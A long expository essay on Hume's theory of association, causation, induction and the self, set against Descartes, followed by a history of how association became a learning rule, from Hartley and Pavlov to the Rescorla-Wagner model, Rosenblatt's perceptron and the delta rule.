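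Hume admits that it is hard to prove the list complete. He suggests that contrast, which might seem to be a fourth relation because one opposite brings the other to mind, is a mixture of causation and resemblance. Owen notes that the principles of association have a different kind of support from the copy principle. Hume reached the copy principle by surveying his perceptions, but he put forward the three relations to explain regularities in thought, so a reader can judge them only by how well they work in the rest of the book.

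Hume's three relations are so broad that one of them can be found behind almost any change of subject once it has happened. Hume sees part of this difficulty. He says that when a great many things share a quality, it leads the mind to none of them in particular, because it offers too much choice. But he has no general rule for which of several related ideas will come next.

### A gentle force

Hume calls association "a gentle force, which commonly prevails". It cannot be a fixed link, because the imagination can separate any two different ideas and people can join ideas that have no natural connection. Someone who thinks of a wound will usually go on to think of the pain, but may think of something unrelated instead.

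Hume calls association "a kind of Attraction", with effects in the mind as remarkable as those attraction has in nature. Isaac Newton had published his theory of gravity in 1687 without claiming to know its cause. Hume takes the same position on association, though scholars disagree about how far Newton was his model. He says the effects of association are obvious everywhere but its causes are mostly unknown, and he traces them to "original qualities of human nature" that he does not claim to explain.

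Later in the *Treatise*, Hume says that he could easily have explained association by making "an imaginary dissection of the brain" and describing how the animal spirits run from one trace into the next and rouse the related ideas. This explanation is close to Descartes's theory of memory. Hume preferred to stop at what experience shows, and he used the explanation only to account for mistakes. In his account, when the spirits swerve a little on their way to one trace and fall into its neighbour, the person goes on reasoning with the wrong idea without noticing.

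### General ideas

Locke had written that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor oblique, neither equal-sided nor unequal, "but all and none of these at once". The Irish philosopher George Berkeley quoted this to attack it, and held that general ideas are only particular ideas that we attach to a word. Hume thought this one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years and set out to prove it. He argues that nobody can think of a line without some definite length, because the length is not separate from the line and so the mind cannot leave it out. He also argues that every impression is definite, and that an idea must be definite too because it is only a fainter impression.

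People can still think about all triangles at once. They notice that many objects resemble one another and give them a single name. After enough practice, hearing the name brings to mind an idea of one of these objects and makes people ready to think of others if needed. Hume says these others are present "only in power".

Suppose someone hears the word "triangle" and pictures one with three equal sides. He then says that the three angles of a triangle are equal. This is true of the triangle he has in mind, but triangles with unequal sides immediately occur to him, and he sees that he was wrong. He could have pictured the same triangle for "figure" or "regular figure", but each term revives a different habit, and so makes him ready to think of different examples.

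Hume uses the same readiness to explain how people reason about things they cannot picture. Descartes had argued that we must have a pure intellect, because we understand the difference between a figure with a thousand sides and one with ten thousand even though we picture the same blur for both. Hume says that we generally have no adequate idea of a thousand, only the power to produce one by means of the decimals, and that this never causes trouble in our reasoning. We also seldom spell out the ideas behind words like "negotiation" and "conquest". But if somebody says that in war the weaker side always resorts to conquest, we notice the absurdity at once, because we are used to connecting those words in other ways.

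All this depends on the right example coming to mind when it is needed. Hume admits that it sometimes doesn't, especially with complicated ideas, and he blames much false reasoning on this. He compares the habit to that of a man who can recite a whole poem once he hears its first word. But the poem always continues in the same way, whereas the triangle someone needs depends on what he has just said. Hume calls the ability to find it "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" and says nobody can explain it.

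### A train of thought

Suppose a man hears a street musician play a tune. Each note gives him a simple impression, and the tune gives him a complex one. The tune sounds like a song his grandmother used to sing, so he thinks of her song (resemblance). She sang it in her kitchen, so he thinks of the kitchen and its stove (contiguity). He once touched that stove, and the thought of touching it makes him think of the pain (cause and effect). This idea is a much weaker copy of the pain he felt, and it produces a new impression, a slight fear.

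So far his memory has kept the kitchen as it was. His imagination can change it, and he may picture the musician playing beside the stove. He then thinks that stoves burn people. The word "stoves" brings to mind his grandmother's, but it also revives his readiness to think of others. He remembers the cold one in his own flat, so he corrects himself and says that lit stoves burn people.

Association brought the cold stove to mind. To see that it conflicts with what he has said, the man also has to compare the two, and Hume treats comparison as distinct from association. People can compare any two ideas, including ideas that would never suggest each other. Hume calls the results "philosophical relations" and lists seven kinds, including contrariety.

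### What the mind starts with

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists five basic functions that Hume attributes to the mind and does not try to explain. The mind copies simple impressions, separates and recombines ideas, and associates ideas by the three relations. It passes liveliness from an impression to the ideas associated with it, and his account of belief depends on this. It also tends to add new relations between things that are already related. For example, we experience an olive and its taste together, so we suppose the taste is located in the olive, though Hume thinks tastes have no location.

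Many feelings are built in as well. Hume says in the *Abstract* that resentment, the love of virtue and all the other passions come directly from nature. Owen points out that Hume traces hunger and the desire to punish one's enemies to instincts that nobody can account for. An instinct to punish enemies is much more specialised than association, which is domain-general.

Hume says in the *Enquiry* that whether this makes him a believer in innate ideas depends on what "innate" means. If it means natural, then everything in the mind is innate. If it means present at birth, the question is not worth arguing about. If it means original, and not copied from any earlier perception, then impressions are innate and ideas are not. He thought nearly everyone could accept this last version, since Locke would readily agree that the passions are instincts, and Nicolas Malebranche, a French follower of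 Descartes, could not name a thought that did not go back to something he had felt. Leibniz would probably not have accepted it, because the principles he called innate were principles of proof, and Hume's principles of association explain only why one idea tends to follow another.

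## 1739 to 1748: Hume against Descartes on causes, certainty and the self

Hume agreed with Descartes that people can prove things by thought alone, but he limited such proofs to quantity and number. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume sorts everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Geometry, algebra and arithmetic deal with relations of ideas. Three times five equals half of thirty whatever the world contains, and Euclid's theorems would still hold if nature had no circles or triangles. In the *Treatise* Hume had thought geometry less exact than arithmetic, because it takes its first principles from how figures look, but in the *Enquiry* he treats them alike.

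The opposite of a matter of fact is always possible. Nobody expects the sun to stay down tomorrow, but the idea makes sense and contains no contradiction, so no proof could rule it out. In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of the book, Hume contrasts this with the claim that the cube root of 64 is half of 10, which he says nobody can distinctly conceive. This test is hard to apply, because mathematicians can take a statement seriously for years before someone proves it false, and it seems odd to say that they conceived nothing distinctly all that time. The distinction can survive even if the test is poor, since a false mathematical statement may contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed yet.

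Hume concludes that nobody can prove by thought alone that anything exists, since we can always conceive that it doesn't. This applies to God as much as to Caesar or the angel Gabriel. Descartes had argued that existence belongs to the idea of a perfect being. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that existence is not a separate idea, so thinking of God as existing adds nothing to the idea of God.

### Learning causes from experience

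People believe many things they neither see nor remember. A man believes that his friend is in France because he got a letter from him, and someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. Hume says that all such reasoning relies on cause and effect, and that people learn what causes what only from experience. Even if Adam's reason was perfect from the start, he could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him. Nor could anyone guess, without trying it, that two smooth slabs of marble will resist a direct pull but slide apart easily.

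Hume expects readers to accept that we learn the effects of gunpowder and magnets only from experience, but not to accept the same about billiard balls. We have seen things push other things all our lives, so we imagine that we could have predicted on our first day in the world that one ball would set another moving. But the motion of the second ball is a separate event from the motion of the first. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back or jump off to one side. We can conceive any of these without contradiction, and we learn only from experience which one happens.

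Millican (2007), in his *Introduction* to the *Enquiry*, explains why Hume's billiard-ball example mattered. Descartes held that the essence of matter is to take up space, and he explained changes in nature by bodies pushing one another. This seemed easier to understand than Aristotle's physics, in which stones fall because they seek their natural place. Hume's argument implies that pushing is only more familiar, not easier to understand. Millican adds that Descartes was less of a rationalist in practice, because he used experiments to find out which mechanisms nature uses.

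Hume would say that even knowing the structure of water and lungs would not have let Adam work out the result, because he would also need to know how things with that structure behave, which again takes experience. Hume thinks explanations can reduce many effects to a few general causes, such as gravity, elasticity and the communication of motion, but can go no further. Geometry helps an engineer calculate how a machine can raise a great weight with a small force, but the engineer still needs a law of motion that somebody discovered by experiment.

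### Expecting the future to resemble the past

A man who has always been nourished by bread expects the next loaf to nourish him too. He is inferring something about bread he has not eaten from the bread he has eaten. Hume accepts that everyone makes this inference, but he asks what argument supports it. The argument would need a further premise, that the future will resemble the past.

Hume finds no way to establish the premise that new cases will be like old ones. A proof is impossible, because we can conceive that nature might change. Something that looks exactly like snow might taste of salt or burn like fire. Experience cannot establish the premise either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Someone who says that the future has always resembled the past is describing only futures that are now past, and whether the next one will be similar is the question at issue.

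In the *Treatise* Hume considers the reply that bread nourishes because it has a power that guarantees this effect. He answers that experience could show at most that the loaves a man has already eaten had this power when he ate them, not that another loaf with the same colour and texture has it.

Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and they disagree about what Hume meant by it. He says that our conclusions from experience "are not founded on reasoning", which may mean that nothing justifies them, or only that they come from another part of the mind. His remarks about eggs and candles concern where these conclusions come from. Eggs look very alike, but nobody expects them all to taste the same, and people become confident about such things only after many trials. Hume thinks reason would draw the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred identical ones. A child burned by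 a candle flame avoids candles, but cannot be following an argument that philosophers have failed to find.

A good argument could still exist without the child knowing it. It is the charge of circularity that threatens to leave the expectation without any justification, and the charge applies equally to Leibniz's view that reason supports the expectation. Computer scientists later proved a related result about learning programs, the no-free-lunch theorem. Hume did not want anyone to stop trusting experience. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, but as a philosopher he wanted to know what the inference rests on.

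### How a belief forms

Hume explains causal inference by custom. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he imagines a person with excellent powers of reasoning who arrives suddenly in the world. At first this person sees one event after another and can infer nothing. Then he sees flame and heat together many times, without exception, which Hume calls constant conjunction. He has still not seen any power by which the flame produces the heat, but the repetition has given him a habit of expecting heat when he sees a flame. He would go on expecting it even if he were convinced that reasoning played no part in the expectation.

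The habit often works without any conscious memory. In the *Treatise*, Hume describes a traveller who stops when he comes to a river. He does not have to recall cases of drowning, because the thought of water leads at once to the thought of sinking, and then to that of suffocating.

Custom produces belief only when it starts from something the person perceives or remembers. Someone who sees a flame will believe there is heat nearby, but someone who merely thinks of a flame will think of heat without believing that any is nearby.

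Hume then has to explain how believing something differs from just thinking of it. If somebody tells him that Caesar died in bed, he understands the claim and has the same ideas as the speaker, but he doesn't believe it. He concludes that belief is a way of having an idea, not an additional idea. People can combine ideas as they like, so if belief were an additional idea, they could believe whatever they chose. They can picture a man's head on a horse's body, but they can't make themselves believe that such an animal ever lived. Hume defines belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". The impression passes some of its liveliness to the idea, as a portrait of an absent friend makes the thought of him more vivid.

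Hume sees a problem with this. A portrait enlivens an idea through resemblance, so if liveliness were enough for belief, resemblance and contiguity should produce beliefs too. He replies that these relations leave the imagination free. Someone in a beautiful garden may imagine the Elysian fields next to it, but could just as easily imagine something else. A cause always leads the mind to its usual effect, and people learn not to rely on connections that they could have made differently.

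A dull history that the reader believes can be less vivid than a good novel. In a passage he added in 1740, Hume admits that he can't find the right words for the difference between believing something and imagining it, and tries "force", "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness". He also says that beliefs have more influence on our thinking and govern what we do. That is a better account, because even a vivid description of a fire in a novel doesn't make readers flee.

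### Nineteen ships out of twenty

Hume also needs degrees of belief, because experience is often mixed. In *Of the probability of causes*, he supposes he has found by long observation that only nineteen of every twenty ships that go to sea return. If he sees twenty ships leave port, he pictures nineteen coming back and one sinking. When he thinks about a single ship, the nineteen images of a safe return combine into one stronger idea. Each image strengthens that idea as another stroke of the pencil brightens a colour without enlarging the figure.

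Hume's example of the lost ship weakens this idea. He says that the mind inclines to the more likely outcome only with the force that remains after subtracting the force of the other side. The belief that a ship will return would therefore have eighteen parts out of twenty, while a modern statistician would put the chance at nineteen in twenty. The two methods always agree on which outcome is more likely, but they measure different things. At even odds, Hume's method leaves no belief at all, though the statistician would still put the chance at one half.

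Hume notices that people can judge differences too small for them to feel. They prefer a side with 10,001 cases in its favour to one with 10,000, though nobody could sense the difference in liveliness. He says they follow a general rule learned from smaller numbers, where the difference is plain.

Hume doesn't conclude from mixed results that nature itself is irregular. A peasant may say only that a clock often goes wrong, but a clockmaker knows that the spring always pushes the wheels in the same way and that a grain of dust can stop them. After enough such discoveries, people come to expect a hidden cause whenever a result surprises them.

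### The idea of necessity

People not only expect a flame to produce heat but also think it must. By the copy principle, the idea of necessity must come from an impression, and Hume looks for one in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*. When one billiard ball hits another, he sees that they touch and that one moves before the other, but he sees nothing that ties the two events together. Further collisions show him nothing new. They can't change one another, so whatever repetition adds must be in the observer. After enough collisions, the observer feels his mind pushed from the sight of one ball approaching to the thought of the other moving. Hume thinks the idea of necessity comes from this feeling. In the *Enquiry*, he says that a man seeing such a collision for the first time could say only that the two events were conjoined, not that they were connected.

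Hume expected readers to find this absurd, since fire would presumably burn wood even if there were no minds. He agrees that objects follow one another in regular ways whether or not anyone is watching, and allows that they may have qualities we know nothing about. But he thinks people mistake the push they feel in their own minds for something in the objects. He blames the mind's tendency "to spread itself on external objects".

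Some of Descartes's followers had concluded that God must produce every motion directly, since matter only takes up space and has no power to move anything. Hume answers that we have no impression of power in God either, so by their reasoning God could not be the cause. He adds that we find no such power in ourselves, because we learn only from experience that our limbs move when we want them to.

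Hume then defines "cause" twice. In both definitions, a cause is an object that comes just before another and is next to it. The first adds that all objects like the cause come just before and next to objects like the effect. The second adds that the two are so united that the idea of one leads the mind to the idea of the other, and an impression of one leads it to a livelier idea of the other.

Hume says his two definitions of cause are two views of the same thing, but they do not cover all the same cases. Two kinds of event on a planet nobody has observed might always occur together, which would satisfy only the definition by regularity. A gambler who has won several times in the same coat may expect to win whenever he wears it, though the coat makes no difference, and this satisfies only the definition by what happens in the mind. According to the teaching notes on Hume Texts Online, a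 website with his works, Hume never clarifies how the definitions are related, which makes his view of causation extremely unclear.

### Rules, experiments and animals

If only experience can reveal causes, then we cannot know by reason alone that one thing is unable to cause another. Hume writes in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* that "Any thing may produce any thing." This undermines the causal principle behind Descartes's main proof of God's existence. Descartes thought reason could show that an imperfect being was unable to produce the idea of perfection, but for Hume only experience could show where that idea comes from.

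But Hume doesn't think people should accept every connection that habit suggests, and he gives eight rules for finding causes. Three repeat his definition: a cause must be next to its effect, come before it and always go with it. The fourth is that the same cause always has the same effect, and the same effect never comes from any other cause. If different things have the same effect, the cause must be something they share. If two similar things have different effects, the cause must be something that differs between them. If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause contributes a part of the effect, but Hume warns against concluding this from a few trials, since warmth is pleasant up to a point and then becomes painful. If something exists for a while without producing the effect, it can't be the whole cause.

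With these rules, a single careful experiment can be enough to identify a cause. Nobody forms a habit from one case, but Hume answers that millions of experiences have taught people that like objects in like circumstances have like effects. An experimenter who has removed everything irrelevant can apply this general habit to a new result at once. Hume's learner therefore not only counts how often things occur together but also changes the circumstances, a step that Pearl says a learner cannot replace by finding patterns in data. It remains unclear whether custom alone explains how people come to follow such rules when their habits favor a different conclusion. Hume suggests that our natural understanding might have managed without writing the rules down.

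Hume thinks that animals draw conclusions in the same way. His section on animals in *First Enquiry*, a modernised text of the same book, starts from the claim that in all reasoning about matters of fact we expect similar effects from similar causes. A dog learns to fear a raised whip, and an old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare is likely to double back. Hume thinks the dogs obviously don't rely on an argument that the future will resemble the past. He thinks people don't either, and concludes that this kind of reasoning is an instinct people share with animals.

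Leibniz had said much the same about dogs, but he thought his astronomer did better by knowing the reason for the sunrise. Hume replies to this kind of view in a note in the *Enquiry*, though he could not have read the *New Essays*, which came out in 1765. He says the usual contrast between reason and experience is superficial, because the principles people credit to reason also rest on observation. On his view, the astronomer has more experience, better organised, and can therefore say when the sun will fail to rise near the North Pole. Hume can explain that success, but he gives up Leibniz's hope that the astronomer at some point understands why nature has to be this way.

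### Doubt before any study

In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume criticizes Descartes by name for recommending a scepticism that comes before all study. On this approach, a philosopher doubts both his opinions and his faculties until he can prove his faculties reliable from some principle that cannot be false. Hume objects that no principle has this special status above others that are just as self-evident. Even if one did, the philosopher could not reason beyond it without using the faculties he doubts. Hume thinks no one could achieve such a doubt, but that if someone did, it would be "entirely incurable".

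The objection resembles Arnauld's charge of circularity, but it is broader because it applies to any way out of the doubt, not only the one that relies on God. Descartes replied to Arnauld that he could trust what he was clearly perceiving at the time. That reply gives him some way to reason here too, but it also means that he had not doubted all his faculties.

*Doubt and Human Nature in Descartes's Meditations* discusses Hume's other complaint, that universal doubt goes against human nature, which would make Descartes misguided or hypocritical for recommending it. Descartes could answer that he did not need to feel the doubt in daily life, only to treat a belief as unproved while he looked for reasons. A person can do that even with a belief he cannot give up.

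Hume approved of a milder version of Descartes's doubt, which he called "a necessary preparative to the study of philosophy" because it frees people from the prejudices of their upbringing. He recommended starting from clear and self-evident principles, advancing cautiously and often reviewing one's conclusions, which is close to what Descartes advised. *A Necessary Preparative to the Study of Philosophy* argues that Hume was right to recommend Descartes's doubt, reasonably understood.

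Hume had less patience with the way Descartes recovered his trust in the senses. To rely on God's truthfulness, he wrote, is "making a very unexpected circuit". He argued that if God's honesty guaranteed the senses, they would never mislead us. He added that once we doubt the whole external world, we have little left from which to prove that God exists. The first objection is not quite fair to Descartes, who thought that God allowed people to make mistakes but gave them the means to correct them.

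Hume had no better proof of an external world than Descartes. A table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, though the real table stays the same size, so Hume argued that we perceive only an image of it. Experience cannot show that objects cause such images, because we experience only the images. He thought scepticism on this point could not be refuted, but that everyday life would soon drive the doubts away.

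### The missing self

Descartes found that he could not doubt his own existence. In *Of personal identity*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues against unnamed philosophers who say that they are conscious at every moment of a single, unchanging self. By the copy principle, the idea of such a self would need an impression that stayed the same throughout life. Hume finds none, since pain gives way to pleasure and grief to joy. When he looks inward, he writes, "I always stumble on some particular perception or other", such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He never finds a separate thing that has these perceptions. He concludes that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions", following one another very quickly. He compares the mind to a theatre, but warns that the mind is only the passing perceptions, with no stage on which they appear.

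Hume then has to explain why we think of the self as a single thing that lasts. We call a ship the same ship after carpenters have replaced most of its timbers, and an oak the same tree it was as a small plant, though none of the plant's original matter remains. Hume thinks we do this because the changes are gradual and the parts work together, so our thoughts follow the changing object as easily as one that hasn't changed. Our perceptions seem like one thing for similar reasons, because memories resemble the perceptions they copy and perceptions cause one another. He also compares the mind to a republic, which remains the same state while its members and even its laws change.

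This does not refute the cogito, which needs neither a sensation of the self nor a self that stays the same for life. Hume can agree that if there is a doubt, there is some thinking. He and Descartes disagree about whether thinking requires a thinker. Descartes assumed that it does. Hume held that each perception is distinct from every other and could exist by itself, because we can consider it by itself. But that inference has the same weakness as Descartes's argument in the *Discourse* that he needed no body to exist. Someone can think of a pain without thinking about whose it is, but it does not follow that a pain could exist without being anyone's.

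The standard reply to Hume is that a bundle of perceptions needs someone to notice it. When he says that he looks into himself and stumbles on perceptions, a critic can ask who is looking. A sound and a pain may occur at the same time without anyone being aware of both together. Hume can answer that noticing is another perception, which represents the earlier ones and belongs to the bundle because they caused it. But resemblance and causation also connect the perceptions of different people. If one man's anger makes another think about anger, the thought resembles the anger and was caused by it, so these relations do not seem to explain why the two belong to different minds.

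Hume was dissatisfied with his account of the self within two years. In an Appendix he published with the last volume of the *Treatise* in 1740, he wrote that he could not satisfactorily explain what unites our perceptions in one consciousness, and he called the difficulty "too hard for my understanding". He could have explained it if perceptions belonged to some simple thing, or if the mind could perceive a real connection between them. But he could not give up his principles that distinct perceptions are distinct existences and that the mind never perceives any real connection between such existences.

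Those two principles don't contradict each other, so scholars still argue about what exactly worried Hume. Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, points out that Hume had originally claimed only that a mind is a bundle as far as we can conceive it. When Hume rewrote his theory of the understanding for the *Enquiry* in 1748, he left out the section on personal identity.

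## 1749 to 1972: how association became a learning rule

Hume chose not to explain what happens in the brain when one idea leads to another. The English physician David Hartley tried to explain it in *Observations on Man* (1749). Descartes had thought that a fluid runs through hollow nerves. Hartley followed Newton, who took nerves to be solid, and supposed that light and sound make tiny particles in them vibrate. Hartley thought that after enough repetition, the brain can produce fainter versions of these vibrations by itself, and that if two of them have often occurred together, one will set off the other.

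Hartley applied association to movement as well as thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley*. A baby closes its hand by reflex on a finger placed in its palm. Later the sight of a toy has the same effect, then the word "grasp", until the child can grasp at will. Practice makes some of these voluntary movements automatic again. A person learning to dance watches his feet at first, and later can feel where they are.

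The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain (1818–1903) related memory to activity in groups of nerve cells. According to the paper *Bain on Neural Networks*, his book *Mind and Body* (1873) contains an early version of a principle usually named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Almost everyone ignored Bain's version, but the general idea that use strengthens links in the nerves became common.

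### Kant's objection

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that association cannot produce a judgement. Someone who has felt weight each time he lifted a stone can say, by association, that if he carries a body, he feels a pressure. He needs more than association to say that the body is heavy, because that is a claim about the body, and its truth does not depend on who lifts it. Kant concluded that the mind must combine its perceptions under concepts of an object, such as substance and cause, which it does not get from experience.

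James Mill (1773–1836), a Scottish follower of Hartley, held the kind of view Kant had objected to. He thought that belief is only a strong association and that reasoning is a chain of associations. On his account, someone who reasons that kings are animals, because kings are men and all men are animals, ends up with the chain "kings, men, animals". But someone who denies that kings are animals thinks of the same things and may pass from one to the next just as easily, so the chain leaves out what the two people disagree about. Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, concluded that belief must contain something besides association. Hume had said that a belief is a livelier idea, but liveliness does not explain how the parts of a thought fit together.

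The psychologists who took up association around 1900 could leave this problem aside, because they measured what animals did.

### Dogs, cats and puzzle boxes

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov was studying digestion in dogs when he noticed that they began to salivate as the attendant who fed them approached. He found that a musical note or a bright colour would have the same effect if he often paired it with food, provided the dog was hungry. This process is called classical conditioning, and Pavlov thought it could turn any sight, sound or smell into a signal.

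In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described experiments on how animals learn new actions, in which he shut cats, dogs and chicks in boxes with food visible outside. A cat had to pull a string or press a lever to get out. It would claw at the bars and push at the gaps until it hit the mechanism by accident, and over repeated trials it escaped faster. Thorndike thought the cat had formed a link between the look of the box and an impulse to act, because ideas alone would not make it move. In his law of effect he proposed that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and discomfort weakens it. B. F. Skinner built his psychology on a similar principle, and Noam Chomsky later attacked him for extending it to language.

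Both kinds of learning resemble the habits that Descartes saw in setters and magpies. Three sets of experiments in the 1960s disproved the earlier view that such learning needs only a pairing close in time and enough repetitions.

### Taste and nausea

The psychologist John Garcia was looking for effects of low doses of radiation on rats. He found few, but the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came in glass. He suspected that the plastic changed the taste of the water.

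In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. They then made some rats sick with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The sick rats had learned mainly to avoid the taste, and the shocked rats mainly to avoid the light and noise. If taste were easier to notice in general, the shocked rats would have avoided it too.

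Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the study had no control groups. Illness alone might make rats wary of any taste for a while, and shock alone might make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats learning which events went together. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but were gone six hours later. They then gave each rat a single pairing of either a light or a taste with either shock or illness. The next day they gave a rat that had been shocked the illness, and a rat that had been made ill the shock, so that all the conditioned rats had experienced both. When tested days later, the rats avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness, but showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

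Rats also avoid a taste when the sickness comes as much as twelve hours later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*. Nearness in time is therefore not necessary for an association. Domjan regards the long delay as an exception, since nobody has found other kinds of learning that bridge even four to six hours. He thinks the pairing of certain cues with certain outcomes matters more. This pairing means that a rat starts with a bias about which cues go with which outcomes, and that bias is more specialised than the general habit Hume used to explain learning about causes.

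### Shocks that the animal already expects

Pairing two things close together is also not sufficient. The psychologist Leon Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper for a symposium in May 1967, described experiments on rats that pressed a bar. When a signal regularly comes before a shock, rats press less during the signal, so the drop in pressing measures their fear of it. Kamin first trained rats to fear one signal, such as a light. He then added a second signal, a noise, and gave the shock after the two together. When he tested the noise alone, these rats hardly feared it, while rats that had received the light and noise together from the start learned to fear it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Both groups had the same pairings of noise and shock, but the first group already expected the shock.

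Robert Rescorla showed in 1968 that conditioning also depends on the shocks that occur without the signal. He gave one group of rats twelve two-minute tones in each session, and twelve half-second shocks at random times, whether or not a tone was on. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell between tones. Both groups received the same number of shocks during the tones, but only the second group came to fear the tone. For the first group, the tone gave no information about when shocks would come, because a shock was just as likely without it.

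### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule that covers both results. Each signal has a strength, which is a number for how much it leads the animal to expect the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes as follows:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total prediction)

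The prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The signals gain strength if the outcome is larger than the prediction and lose strength if it is smaller. If the two are equal, their strengths don't change.

Suppose the shock counts as 100 and the learning rate is 0.2. The light starts at 0. On the first trial the error is 100, so the light gains 20. On the second the error is 80, so it gains 16 and reaches 36. After twenty trials it is at almost 99. The experimenter then adds the noise, which starts at 0. The total prediction is still almost 99, so the error is just over 1 and the noise gains about 0.2. After eight trials with both signals, the noise has reached only about 0.6.

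For rats that had no earlier training, the light and the noise both start with a strength of 0. On the first trial the error is 100 and each gains 20. On the second, their total is 40, the error is 60 and each gains 12. After eight pairings with shock, each has a strength of about 49. In the rats that had earlier training, the same eight pairings give the noise a strength of less than 1.

Rescorla's result follows if the experimental room is treated as a signal that is always present. Shocks between the tones strengthen the association between the room and shock until the room predicts shocks at the rate they occur. Because the rate is the same during the tones, the tone ends up with no associative strength of its own.

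The rule also predicts that another pairing with the shock can weaken a signal that has always come with it, which would surprise anyone who thinks of association as a footpath worn deeper by use. If a rat is trained on the light and the noise separately until each has a strength of 100, and the two are then presented together with the usual shock, the total prediction is 200, the error is −100, and each signal loses 20 on the first trial. Later experiments found such losses in rats.

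The rule became one of the most influential in psychology. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications to verbal learning, social psychology and how people judge correlations. But the rule has known failures, including its inability to explain Garcia and Koelling's result. In the full version, the learning rate is one number for the signal multiplied by another for the outcome. If taste has a higher number than light, rats should learn about taste faster with shock as well as with illness. To match rats' actual behavior, the rule would need a separate rate for each combination of signal and outcome. The rule also treats the loss of a fear as a loss of strength in the learned association, but a fear that seems to have gone can suddenly come back.

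Rescorla and Wagner, like Kamin, explained blocking by what the animal has already predicted. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed a rival kind of theory, in which the signal loses its power to enter into new associations. Both kinds of theory predict blocking, so the basic experiment does not distinguish between them.

### Machines that learn by reward

By then, computer scientists had spent more than twenty years trying to build this kind of learning into machines. In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". Whenever its instructions did not settle what to do next, the machine would choose at random. A pain signal would cancel its recent choices, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.

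In 1950 Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and then educating it, because this seemed easier than programming an adult mind. He imagined the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". This is close to the blank mind that critics attribute to Hume. But Turing thought reward and punishment would not be enough, because they convey very little information at a time. He also wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language, and he considered building in a complete system of logic. He had tried to teach one such machine, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

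Marvin Minsky, later a leading critic of simple networks, built one of the first in 1951. His Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, or SNARC, had forty artificial connections and simulated rats running through mazes. Each connection passed on a signal with a certain probability. When a simulated rat reached its goal, the operator gave a reward by hand, and the machine made the connections that had just been active more likely to pass on signals in the future. Minsky consulted Skinner closely while building it.

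The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt explicitly linked his machine to the philosophers in *The Perceptron* (1958), where he distinguished two views of memory. On the first, the brain stores coded images of what it has sensed and compares new sensations with them. He traced the second to "the tradition of British empiricism". On this view, "the images of stimuli may never really be recorded at all", and experience leaves only new connections that make some responses more likely than others. Rosenblatt wrote that his theory took "the empiricist, or 'connectionist'" position.

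This description fits Hume badly in one respect, because Hume thought ideas are images of impressions. Rosenblatt's view of memory is closer to Descartes's theory of the brain, in which a memory is a tendency of certain pores to reopen. But Rosenblatt resembles Hume in assuming little built-in content. He assumed that the most important networks in the brain are mostly random at birth, and that experience forms the rest.

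Rosenblatt's perceptron has a "retina" of points that respond to light. Each of the association cells behind it receives connections from a random selection of these points, and fires if its inputs add up to more than a fixed threshold. The association cells send signals to response units, one for each possible answer. At first the answer to a picture is random. Reinforcement then raises the value of the active cells, so that the same picture, or a similar one, will tend to bring the same answer again. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with several thousand cells would make hardly any mistakes in telling squares from circles, and he simulated several versions on an IBM 704 computer. Because each association is spread over many cells, removing some of them would make all the machine's answers slightly worse without erasing any one memory.

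In a company magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced a machine able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". His scientific paper was more modest. The perceptron could learn to name an object's colour if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right. But it would usually fail at instructions such as "Name the object left of the square", which depend on a relation between two things. Rosenblatt thought that following them would take a system more advanced in principle.

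### From the delta rule to language models

In the 1958 paper, reinforcement mostly strengthened whatever had been active. Rosenblatt soon moved to procedures that changed the weights when the machine made a mistake. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a rule of this kind, now called the delta rule, which trains a unit that adds up its weighted inputs:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

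If each input is 1 when its signal is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is the sum of the weights of the signals present, which is Rescorla and Wagner's total prediction. The weight of each present signal changes by the learning rate times the error, and the weights of absent signals do not change. The two rules are therefore the same, though one came from engineering and the other from experiments on animals.

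The form of the delta rule follows from using the squared error to measure how poorly the unit performs. The rule changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the squared error. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* therefore treats conditioning as a case of this general method of optimisation.

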